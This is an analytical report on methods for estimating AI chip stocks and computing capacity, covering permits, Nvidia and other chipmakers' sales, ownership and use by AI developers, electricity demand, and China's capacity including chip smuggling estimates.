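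Permit rules also vary by place. In Tennessee, equipment needs no air permit if it emits less than 5 tons of each regulated pollutant and less than 1,000 pounds of each hazardous one per year. The state's environmental agency, TDEC, says backup generators at data centers on the grid typically qualify for this exemption or for a standard "permit by rule". Researchers may therefore find far fewer records for such a site than for a similar one in Virginia. Four Tennessee counties, including Shelby, run their own air programs, so the state's records don't cover their permits. Outside the United States, researchers may find no comparable documents.

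Local governments sometimes agree to keep a project secret. Officials may sign non-disclosure agreements before a company reveals its name or how much power and water it wants, and they may black out those details when they release documents. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use from The Oregonian newspaper, arguing that the figures were a trade secret. The city released the figures in December 2022, and they showed that Google was using more than a quarter of its water.

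When one agency withholds information, researchers can sometimes fill the gap by requesting a different document from another agency. For example, a city may redact the electricity demand in its agreement with a developer while the state publishes the number and rating of the generators.

### Mandatory reporting

The European Union collects data directly from operators. Under rules that the European Commission adopted in 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report their installed IT power, floor area, energy consumption, water use and other details to a European database every year. The public database gives only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole, which can help researchers check a national estimate but not an estimate for one site. Operators also don't have to report how many AI chips they have.

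In the United States, Business Insider had to assemble its national survey from separate state and local records. The EPA's January 2026 statement on pollution could also help researchers. If regulators follow it, companies will have to apply for permits for temporary turbines, and researchers will be able to get the number and rating of those turbines from permit files instead of having to count them from the air.

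## Company accounts and chip sales

Satellite images and permits reveal one site at a time, but company accounts let researchers make supply-side estimates, which start from the total number of chips sold. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Researchers divide that revenue by the average price of a chip to get a rough count, which depends heavily on prices that Nvidia doesn't publish.

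### Counting Nvidia's chips from its revenue

Nvidia's main generations in recent years were Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Epoch AI estimates the sales of each generation with a simple formula:

**chips sold = compute revenue × the generation's share of it ÷ average price per chip**

*Compute revenue.* Nvidia splits its data center revenue into networking, such as cables and switches, and "compute", which is mostly chips and servers. Compute brought in $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next, and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent from compute revenue for software and cloud services.

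Epoch AI estimates the split between chip generations mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, they said that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data center revenue, and nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter. Epoch AI also separates out the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20.

*Price* is the hardest part to estimate. In 2024, the Financial Times cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000–23,000 for an H100, while CNBC reported that analysts generally said $25,000–40,000. Some of the difference depends on whether the price includes a share of the server. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that an eight-chip server cost about $34,000 per chip, including $24,000 for the chip itself. Nvidia sells some chips alone and some in complete servers, so its average revenue per chip should be between the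 two. Epoch AI assumes $25,000–32,000 for Hopper chips sold in 2024.

At those prices, $10 billion of revenue could correspond to anywhere from about 310,000 to 400,000 chips. Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. A program repeatedly picks a price, a revenue split and the other inputs at random from their plausible ranges, then calculates the number of chips. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% interval. Epoch AI notes that most of its intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the estimate.

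Even a small disagreement about price matters over a whole generation. Epoch AI's model attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper chips outside China up to October 2025:

$126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million chips

$126 billion ÷ $25,000 = 5.0 million chips

### How the model compares with Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many chips the company had shipped outside China up to October. This gave researchers a rare chance to check the method:

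| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |

An Nvidia slide gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, and the company's CEO, Jensen Huang, counted each piece as a GPU. Anyone who copied the number without reading the small print would have overestimated Blackwell sales by a factor of two.

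The Hopper result looks good, but it is not a fully independent check. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in January, its researchers found a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended. Fixing it raised the estimate of Hopper chips above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so the researchers raised their price assumptions, which brought the estimate back to nearly its original value.

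Huang also said that the 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's model has about the same number of chips but $26 billion more revenue, so its average price is closer to $30,000. Huang may have rounded down. He may also have left out server parts, which Nvidia includes in its compute revenue, though that would be odd for a sales total. Epoch AI ignores a cheaper chip, the L40, and so counts L40 sales as Hopper revenue, but one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of these sales for 2023. Of these explanations, only rounding might account for the whole difference on its own.

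The Blackwell figure is a better test because Epoch AI did not adjust its price estimates to match it. Rounding can't explain this gap, since 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million pieces of silicon, and a listed company would be unlikely to round that up to 6 million. The model may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, but that would explain less than half of the shortfall. The 300,000 extra Hopper chips represent about $8 billion, enough to buy only some 210,000 Blackwell chips at $40,000 each. Epoch AI may also have set Blackwell prices too high, because it assumed that customers bought the chips in expensive NVL72 racks, and the versions sold separately cost less.

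The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, 6.8 million against 7 million, but not in computing capacity, because a Blackwell chip has about as much capacity as 2.5 H100s. The model's total is 10.7 million H100e, 7% below Nvidia's 11.5 million. This is still much more accurate than most estimates of single sites.

### Other chipmakers disclose less

AMD said that it sold more than $5 billion of AI chips in 2024. At $10,000–15,000 each, the price of its main AI chip that year, that would be roughly 330,000–500,000 chips. For most other periods, AMD's accounts combine sales of AI chips and ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to guess the split. For the second quarter of 2025, it put AI chips at 25–40% of the combined sales.

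**Google** used its TPUs itself until recently, so it had no sales to report. But it buys them through Broadcom, which helps design them and has them made. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of revenue from AI chips and networking in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said that custom AI chips made up about 65–70% of such revenue, which implies $8–8.5 billion from custom chips. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, which it disclosed because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves about $7–7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google's share was about $12 billion in 2025, with less evidence about other customers.

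There is no market price to divide by, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a margin of 50% and about $14,300 at 65%, the two ends of Epoch AI's range. One outside research firm put the v7 at $8,000, while The Information reported $12,000, the same as Epoch AI's median.

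The mix of TPU generations is even less certain because Google publishes almost nothing about it, and Epoch AI relies on conversations with experts. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates of the mix and margins after such conversations. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36%, because Epoch AI now assumed a faster move to more powerful chips.

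Broadcom's accounts have since become harder to interpret, because researchers can no longer subtract one known customer's share of revenue and assume the rest comes from Google. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reported that Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, not far below its total for all of 2025. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are also growing.

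**Amazon** shows how far off an estimate can be without sales figures. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the sites Amazon built for Anthropic and a guess at their share of all Trainium2 chips. On February 5, Amazon told investors that it had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI's estimate was 1.8 times that figure, and correcting it removed about 700,000 H100e from the world total. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3 because it has too little evidence to estimate it.

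**Huawei** doesn't publish sales of its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI chooses between analysts' figures. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. The research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the U.S. Commerce Department gave 200,000 for all Ascends, perhaps counting only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis because its work was more detailed, and arrived at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000–620,000. That interval is too narrow because it excludes a serious estimate that Epoch AI had considered. Bernstein's numbers convert to about 390,000 H100e with the same performance figures.

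A small company can be easier to measure than a large one. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, publishes the number of chips it sells, which was 117,436 in 2025. Epoch AI used the company's revenue to estimate that about 7,200 of these were cheap chips for small devices, leaving about 110,000 AI chips, or roughly 29,000 H100e.

### Global totals

Epoch AI adds up chipmakers' sales and estimates that the world total for AI chips from 2022 to the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e, about half of it sold in 2025. Nvidia accounts for over 13 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million in January 2026, before figures for the end of 2025 were complete.

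If the total were as uncertain as a typical estimate for one type of chip, its 90% interval would be about 13–30 million H100e. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because an overestimate for one company can offset an underestimate for another, and Nvidia's disclosures limit the error in the largest part of the total. The total leaves out smaller chipmakers, which Epoch AI believes have less than 10% of world capacity. It still counts chips that owners have retired.

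A sold chip may not be running yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the finished machines can take weeks or months to reach a data center and start work. Assuming an average delay of one quarter, Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025. Its models allow for delays of half a quarter to two quarters.

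Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, twice what it shipped the quarter before.

The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

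These growth rates measure only peak arithmetic. Epoch AI has built an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips, and by that measure the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year.

### Dividing the total among owners

Owners rarely publish how many chips they bought. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with the company's statements about its biggest customers, which need careful reading because they may group customers differently. In July 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which probably means Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In January 2026, it attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers", which included Meta. Since the second group had an additional company but about the same percentage, the figures imply that the big companies' share had fallen.

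Epoch AI divides this revenue further using estimates from Bloomberg and the market research firm Omdia. These estimates imply that in 2024 Microsoft provided about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch AI then compares the result with the companies' investment spending. If Meta had stayed at 11% in 2025, the share of Meta's total investment that went to Nvidia would have fallen, which is unlikely because AI was driving that investment. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%.

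Big customers also pay less per chip, so their share of chips is larger than their share of revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the number of chips should increase by a factor of:

**(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

With half the market and a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips), is much easier to measure. Its stock-market filing lists 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. The increase equals 1,472 watts per added GPU, within about 1% of the 1,454 watts Epoch AI calculates from the specifications of an H100 server. In 2025, CoreWeave published only its power, so Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to guess the mix of chips. It estimated that CoreWeave had 497,000 GPUs running at the end of the year, with a combined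 capacity of 781,000 H100e (interval 758,000–805,000).

Epoch AI's write-up then adds 79,000 chips waiting for installation and gives a total of 520,000, but the sum is about 576,000. The 79,000 is probably wrong, because the power CoreWeave was about to bring online would support only around 30,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, counting all makes of chip, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone had around 25%, about three quarters of it in TPUs. Roughly a quarter of the capacity in Nvidia chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't list individually. Many are neoclouds, some are backed by governments outside the United States, and some of the chips went to China illegally.

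### From owners to users

A list of chip owners can't show which AI developers have the most computing capacity, because developers can rent chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that it credits rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have almost none. Some capacity is rented more than once. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, then rents some of that capacity to its own customers.

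In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave separate estimates of chip use. The table compares them with chip ownership at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| Developer | Owned by the developer or its parent | Used by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
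| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 (1.87–2.84) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | About 0.55 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

The "owned" column counts delivered chips, some of which were not yet running. SpaceXAI's use is slightly higher than its ownership, perhaps because the ownership estimate is several months older. Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably operating.

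The evidence behind these rows varies a lot. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 GW of computing power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes this is most likely IT power, and converts each year's increase into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the power-based estimate of 1.74 million. The two methods agreed less well for 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

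The estimate of Anthropic's capacity depends on a memo from a rival, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% of what OpenAI spent. Both could be true if most of Anthropic's growth came late in the year, or if its Amazon and Google chips were much cheaper to rent. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI". That seems a little strong, because the published intervals imply about an 8% chance that Anthropic had more capacity, if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

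The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta involve more guesswork because neither parent company says how much capacity its AI lab gets. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, which comes to 46% overall. It also assumes that 69% of Google's chips were running:

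4.98 million × 69% × 46% = 1.58 million H100e

Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab got about half of the company's chips, but calls this estimate "pretty rough". Its interval for the lab's share is 33% to 80%.

All these figures describe the end of 2025, and rentals can change quickly. In 2026, for example, Anthropic took over the computing capacity of Colossus 1 without a change in the data center's ownership. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its cloud bill for all of 2025.

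### From chips to electricity

Researchers can also use chip sales to estimate how much electricity AI might need. Epoch AI multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other overhead. It estimated that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of total facility power, close to the peak demand of New York State.

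The factor of 2.5 comes from a data center full of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, and it may be lower at other sites. Epoch AI's factors for a hyperscaler's custom chips come to 2.09, and applying them everywhere would reduce the total to 25 GW. The 30 GW total also holds only if every chip is running at full power. If four fifths of the chips were installed and their sites ran at 60–80% of capacity on average, actual demand would be 14–19 GW, or roughly 125–170 terawatt-hours a year.

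*Artificial intelligence: Supply chain constraints and energy implications* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) estimates AI's electricity demand from chip production. Advanced AI chips need special packaging that joins the processor to its memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of it. TSMC's packaging capacity therefore limits how many chips the industry can make. Multiplying an estimate of that limit by the power of each chip and its server gives an estimate of electricity demand. In May 2025, de Vries-Gao projected that AI systems could need up to 23 GW by the end of the year. This is lower than Epoch AI's 30 GW, but the 23 GW figure was a forecast, and the two may not include the same overhead.

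Packaging data would be most useful for checking estimates based on revenue, because errors in chip prices don't affect packaging data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a dataset of the packaging, memory and advanced silicon that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use. But the dataset is built on Epoch AI's sales estimates, so it can't independently confirm them.

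Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, uses equipment shipments to estimate how much electricity the country's data centers use. In the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi and colleagues (2024) added up several years of server shipments, removed machines old enough to have been retired, and multiplied the rest by their typical power use. They then added storage, networking and cooling. They estimated that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 20 GW and about 4.4% of the country's electricity. That total covers every kind of data center, so it can't be compared directly with the figures for AI chips. They projected 325–580 terawatt-hours for 2028. The range is wide because the total depends on how many AI servers companies buy and how heavily they use them.

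## Tenders, trade data and court files: estimating China's capacity

The methods described so far work best in the United States, where agencies publish permits and big chip buyers report to investors. Researchers have fewer such documents for China. Some Chinese data center owners also have good reason to hide what they run, because the United States restricts exports of the best AI chips to China. To estimate China's capacity, researchers combine satellite images with local government notices, tenders, customs figures, court cases and sellers' advertisements.

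### Where the usual evidence runs out

Researchers find few Chinese building or equipment permits online, so they can rarely look up a generator's rating or a cooling tower's water flow. Official announcements are easier to find, but Pilz and colleagues report that they are hard to convert into chip counts because many omit the number format, combine several sites or count racks.

The number of chips per rack and the number format can each change an estimate a lot. Huawei's CloudMatrix system spreads 384 chips over 16 racks, or 24 per rack, according to Epoch AI, while Nvidia's NVL72 has 72 per rack. A site with 1,000 racks could have 24,000 chips or 72,000. The number format matters almost as much. In 2025, Urumqi Jiangsuan issued a tender that outlined a 20,000-petaflop computing hub in Xinjiang, according to a news report on LexisNexis. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The hub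 would have about 10,000 H100 equivalents if the figure is for 8-bit arithmetic and 20,000 if it is for 16-bit.

Local governments also announce planned investments, but these totals exceed what has been built. China planned about $55 billion of investment in its main data center hubs. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* found that announced projects already came to almost 75% of that amount, although builders had not started building some of them.

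Fieldwork is difficult too. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) note that investigators traced Western chips to Russia with the help of Ukrainian soldiers, who collected Russian military hardware. Investigators have no equivalent help in China, where people who gather evidence risk punishment by the state. Some researchers withhold their methods to protect their sources.

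### Huawei's Horinger site

The most detailed public estimate for a Chinese site covers Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on November 6, estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI reached these figures.

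Builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. The buildings in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye excluded them as unlikely to hold AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment. They used Epoch AI's cooling model to estimate that the four could support 286 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI then checked which buildings were running. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves colored "ghosts" in the image. Epoch AI saw these at Building 1 in June 2025, Building 4 in May 2026 and Building 5 in August 2026. In March 2026, water vapor also appeared to be above some of Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4 had no visible vapor that month and a crane stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as running until May. Moving fans and vapor are good evidence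 that the cooling is on, but engineers may also run the fans while testing a new building.

Building 2 had shown no signs of operation, so the 170 MW covers only the other three buildings. A local government announcement said the building had passed a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that construction was over, allowed three months for installing servers, and forecast that the building would open in late December.

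Some racks may be empty even in a working building, so Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district, the Horinger New Area. For all four buildings, 286 MW × 76% is about 217 MW, which matches Epoch AI's forecast of 216 MW for December. This is one of the weakest steps, because a district average may not fit three new buildings. The same method would give about 107,000 H100e if they were full and 53,000 if they were half full.

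Cottier and Bye inferred the types of chip from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips entered use four months after sale. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100. They put the total capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000–141,000.

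| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Four complete buildings with dense cooling | Satellite images | Observed |
| Three of them running | Moving fans, vapor, parked cars | Observed signs, with operation inferred |
| 286 MW of IT power in the four | Cooling model | Estimated from visible equipment |
| Building 2 structurally complete | Local acceptance filing | Reported |
| Three months to install its servers | Typical schedule | Assumed |
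| 76% of racks in use | Figure for the whole district | Reported, but assumed for each building |
| Mostly Ascend 910C chips | Estimated sales and a four-month delay | Assumed |
| 0.76 H100e per 910C | Huawei's disclosures | Reported |

The occupancy rate also affects the forecast for Building 6, which is still under construction. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI assumes that it will use the 950DT version and be 76% occupied, which gives 76,000 chips. Each has about half the computing capacity of an H100, so the building would add about 38,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100e. The forecast excludes an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

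Cottier and Bye checked their estimate against Huawei's total sales. It would put about 11% of all 910Cs at Horinger, which is plausible. But they had used the same sales data to choose the chips, so the check shows only that Huawei had enough of them.

Horinger's exact computing capacity is uncertain, but it is very likely far below that of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in the United States. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much, and even the top of the interval would give Horinger only 13% of Colossus 2's capacity. Part of the gap is due to chip efficiency, as Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt of IT power, against about 1,180 at Colossus 2. Of the Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed in depth, only Huawei's Wuhu campus and VNET's Bayin Ulanqab were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

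Larger sites are planned. TechNode reported that the AI company DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The chips would provide about 81,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 320,000 chips of this type in 2026, so DeepSeek would need about half of that output.

### The Xinjiang plans: 115,000 chips on paper

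Companies' plans can differ greatly from what they install, as a much-cited Bloomberg investigation shows. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in the country's western deserts. Its reporters had reviewed investment approvals, tenders and corporate filings, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

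3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 data centers in the last quarter of 2024. The developers wanted H100s and H200s, which U.S. rules barred Nvidia from selling to China at the time. About 70% of the chips, or 80,500, would go to a single compound in Yiwu County. In another project, the energy company Nyocor planned to install 625 servers with eight chips each, starting with 250.

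Bloomberg also confirmed that there was a construction site in Yiwu County. But The Decoder noted that the project documents did not show how the developers would get the chips. An investment approval records what a company proposed to a local government, and a developer seeking cheap land or electricity may have reason to propose an impressive project.

Enough chips may not have been available either. *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul* (2025) reported that two former U.S. officials thought there were about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in all of China. The plans called for 115,000. The officials could have been wrong, but Bloomberg's other sources also doubted that smugglers could supply that many to these projects.

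Several outlets repeated the story, and some presented planned purchases as completed ones. The Asia Business Daily's headline was *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, although the article itself described chips "scheduled to be installed". All these accounts rely on Bloomberg's documents, so they count as one source.

A tender is somewhat stronger evidence than an investment approval, because the buyer has specified a product and asked for bids. In July 2025, a firm owned by Binhai County, in eastern China, sought 48 servers with a total of 384 H200 chips, for delivery by the end of the year, according to the report on LexisNexis. The tender shows only what the firm wanted. A notice naming the winning bidder would show that someone had agreed to supply the servers, and a delivery record would show that they arrived. Some Chinese organizations also rent time on servers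 with banned chips, so a company can use such chips without importing any.

### Estimating illegal imports

In 2025, people still disagreed about whether many AI chips were being smuggled into China. The Decoder reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a U.S. Commerce Department official, considered the smuggling an established fact, while Nvidia's chief executive had said there was no evidence of it. Starting from three kinds of evidence, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into the country in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

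*Court cases and investigations* give the most detail about single deals. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people suspected of misrepresenting the final destination of AI servers worth $390 million, which had gone to Malaysia. Researchers can estimate the number of chips from that sum if they have a price per chip. In another case, reported by The Information, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the Singapore servers would contain about 7,800 chips. Their value does not show how many reached China, and court files cover only smugglers who were caught.

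The $120 million order also shows why smuggling is hard to detect. A broker in Malaysia helped the buyer set up a shell company there, with a website and email address, and rented data center space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later, the chips went to China.

*Sellers' advertisements* are easier to collect but less reliable. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for single cards. On one of the sites, some sellers gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives a total of about 98,000 chips:

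57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

Some of the listings are probably fake, and two sellers may be offering the same stock. But the largest deals probably never appear online. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings as evidence that a market exists, but call the total "likely unreliable".

*Trade anomalies* are unusual jumps in sales to a third country. Customs data analyzed by Nikkei Asia showed that shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. For AI chips, Grunewald and Fist point to Singapore, which accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than local AI companies seem to need. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where it sends the bill and has said almost all of the goods billed to Singapore go elsewhere. Customs records are also of little use for tracing the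 last part of the journey, since smugglers have labeled shipments as tea or toys.

### Why the range is so wide

Grunewald and Fist could not add up known cases, because most smuggling goes unreported. They built a Monte Carlo model instead, mainly of small sellers who buy through shell companies:

**chips per year = number of sellers × chips per seller per month × 12**

The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 sellers. They had much less evidence about sales, so they used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month per seller. The formula gives about 7,800 chips a year with both inputs at their lowest and 1.8 million with both at their highest. Most of this spread comes from sales per seller, which vary by a factor of 59, compared with about four for the number of sellers.

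The low end of the sales range comes from news reports, which suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller per year. At that rate, seventy sellers would sell only 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the median estimate. Grunewald and Fist had some reason to estimate more, because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. But nobody knows how common such large deals are, and the median depends heavily on that.

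The model also includes a second route, in which real cloud companies in Southeast Asia buy chips and secretly pass many of them on. One to ten companies might each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40–99% of them, which could add from 4,000 to nearly a million chips. Grunewald and Fist gave a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes in 2024, a 75% chance that they used only the first, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

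They acknowledge that they focused on ways smuggling could succeed and may have understated the difficulties. In 2023, they had estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their new median estimate was 11 times that number.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the approach to 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 176,000–565,000. The median was 240,000 before news broke that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The interval is probably too narrow, since one case could raise the estimate by 30%. Its upper bound is about three times its lower bound, compared with about 45 times for the CNAS interval for 2024, which ChinaTalk gives as 17,500–780,000.

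The figures of 140,000 and 312,000 are in different units, so the increase does not mean that smugglers moved twice as many chips. The first counts chips, mostly H100s and H200s, and the second is in H100e. By 2025 the most popular smuggled chip was reportedly the B200, which has 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100. If every smuggled chip had been a B200, 312,000 H100e would be about 125,000 chips.

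### Published totals for China

ChinaTalk also made one of the few public estimates of all the computing capacity available to China. It added four parts:

| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
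| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The interval for the total comes from adding the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors are independent, this is too wide for a 90% interval, because the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were far off in the same direction. Treating the errors as independent gives roughly 2.2–4.0 million. A second ChinaTalk article started from how much computing China's AI models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are so uncertain that such a close match is partly luck.

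Chinese officials give totals in exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second). Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an official figure of 788 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025 and the research firm IDC's projection of 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year. An H100 can do about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so the two figures equal about 800,000 and 1 million H100e.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gave a much higher figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. The figure has no number format, so it could equal 800,000 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic or 1.6 million in 16-bit. Capacity may really have doubled in six months, but the official total would also double, with hardly any new chips, if it switched from 16-bit to 8-bit figures.

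Mixing up number formats can also make China appear to have far exceeded its targets. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Strider and SCSP, 2025) gives the government's goal for 2025 as 105 exaflops of AI computing, less than a seventh of the total that officials reported in June. That goal was probably measured in 32-bit arithmetic. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives a 32-bit target of 300 exaflops for all the country's computing, and 105 exaflops would be 35% of that, a plausible share for AI. An H100 is about 15 times slower in standard 32-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, so a goal of 105 exaflops could mean about 106,000 H100s at 16 bits or 1.6 million at 32 bits.

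The biggest difference between ChinaTalk's total and the official ones is probably that ChinaTalk includes chips rented abroad. Without them, its estimate falls to 1.8 million H100e, close to the official total for the end of 2025 if that total was measured at 16-bit precision. ChinaTalk compared its full 2.8 million with Epoch AI's world total of 20 million and concluded that China had access to more than an eighth of the world's capacity. The share physically in China would be about 9%.

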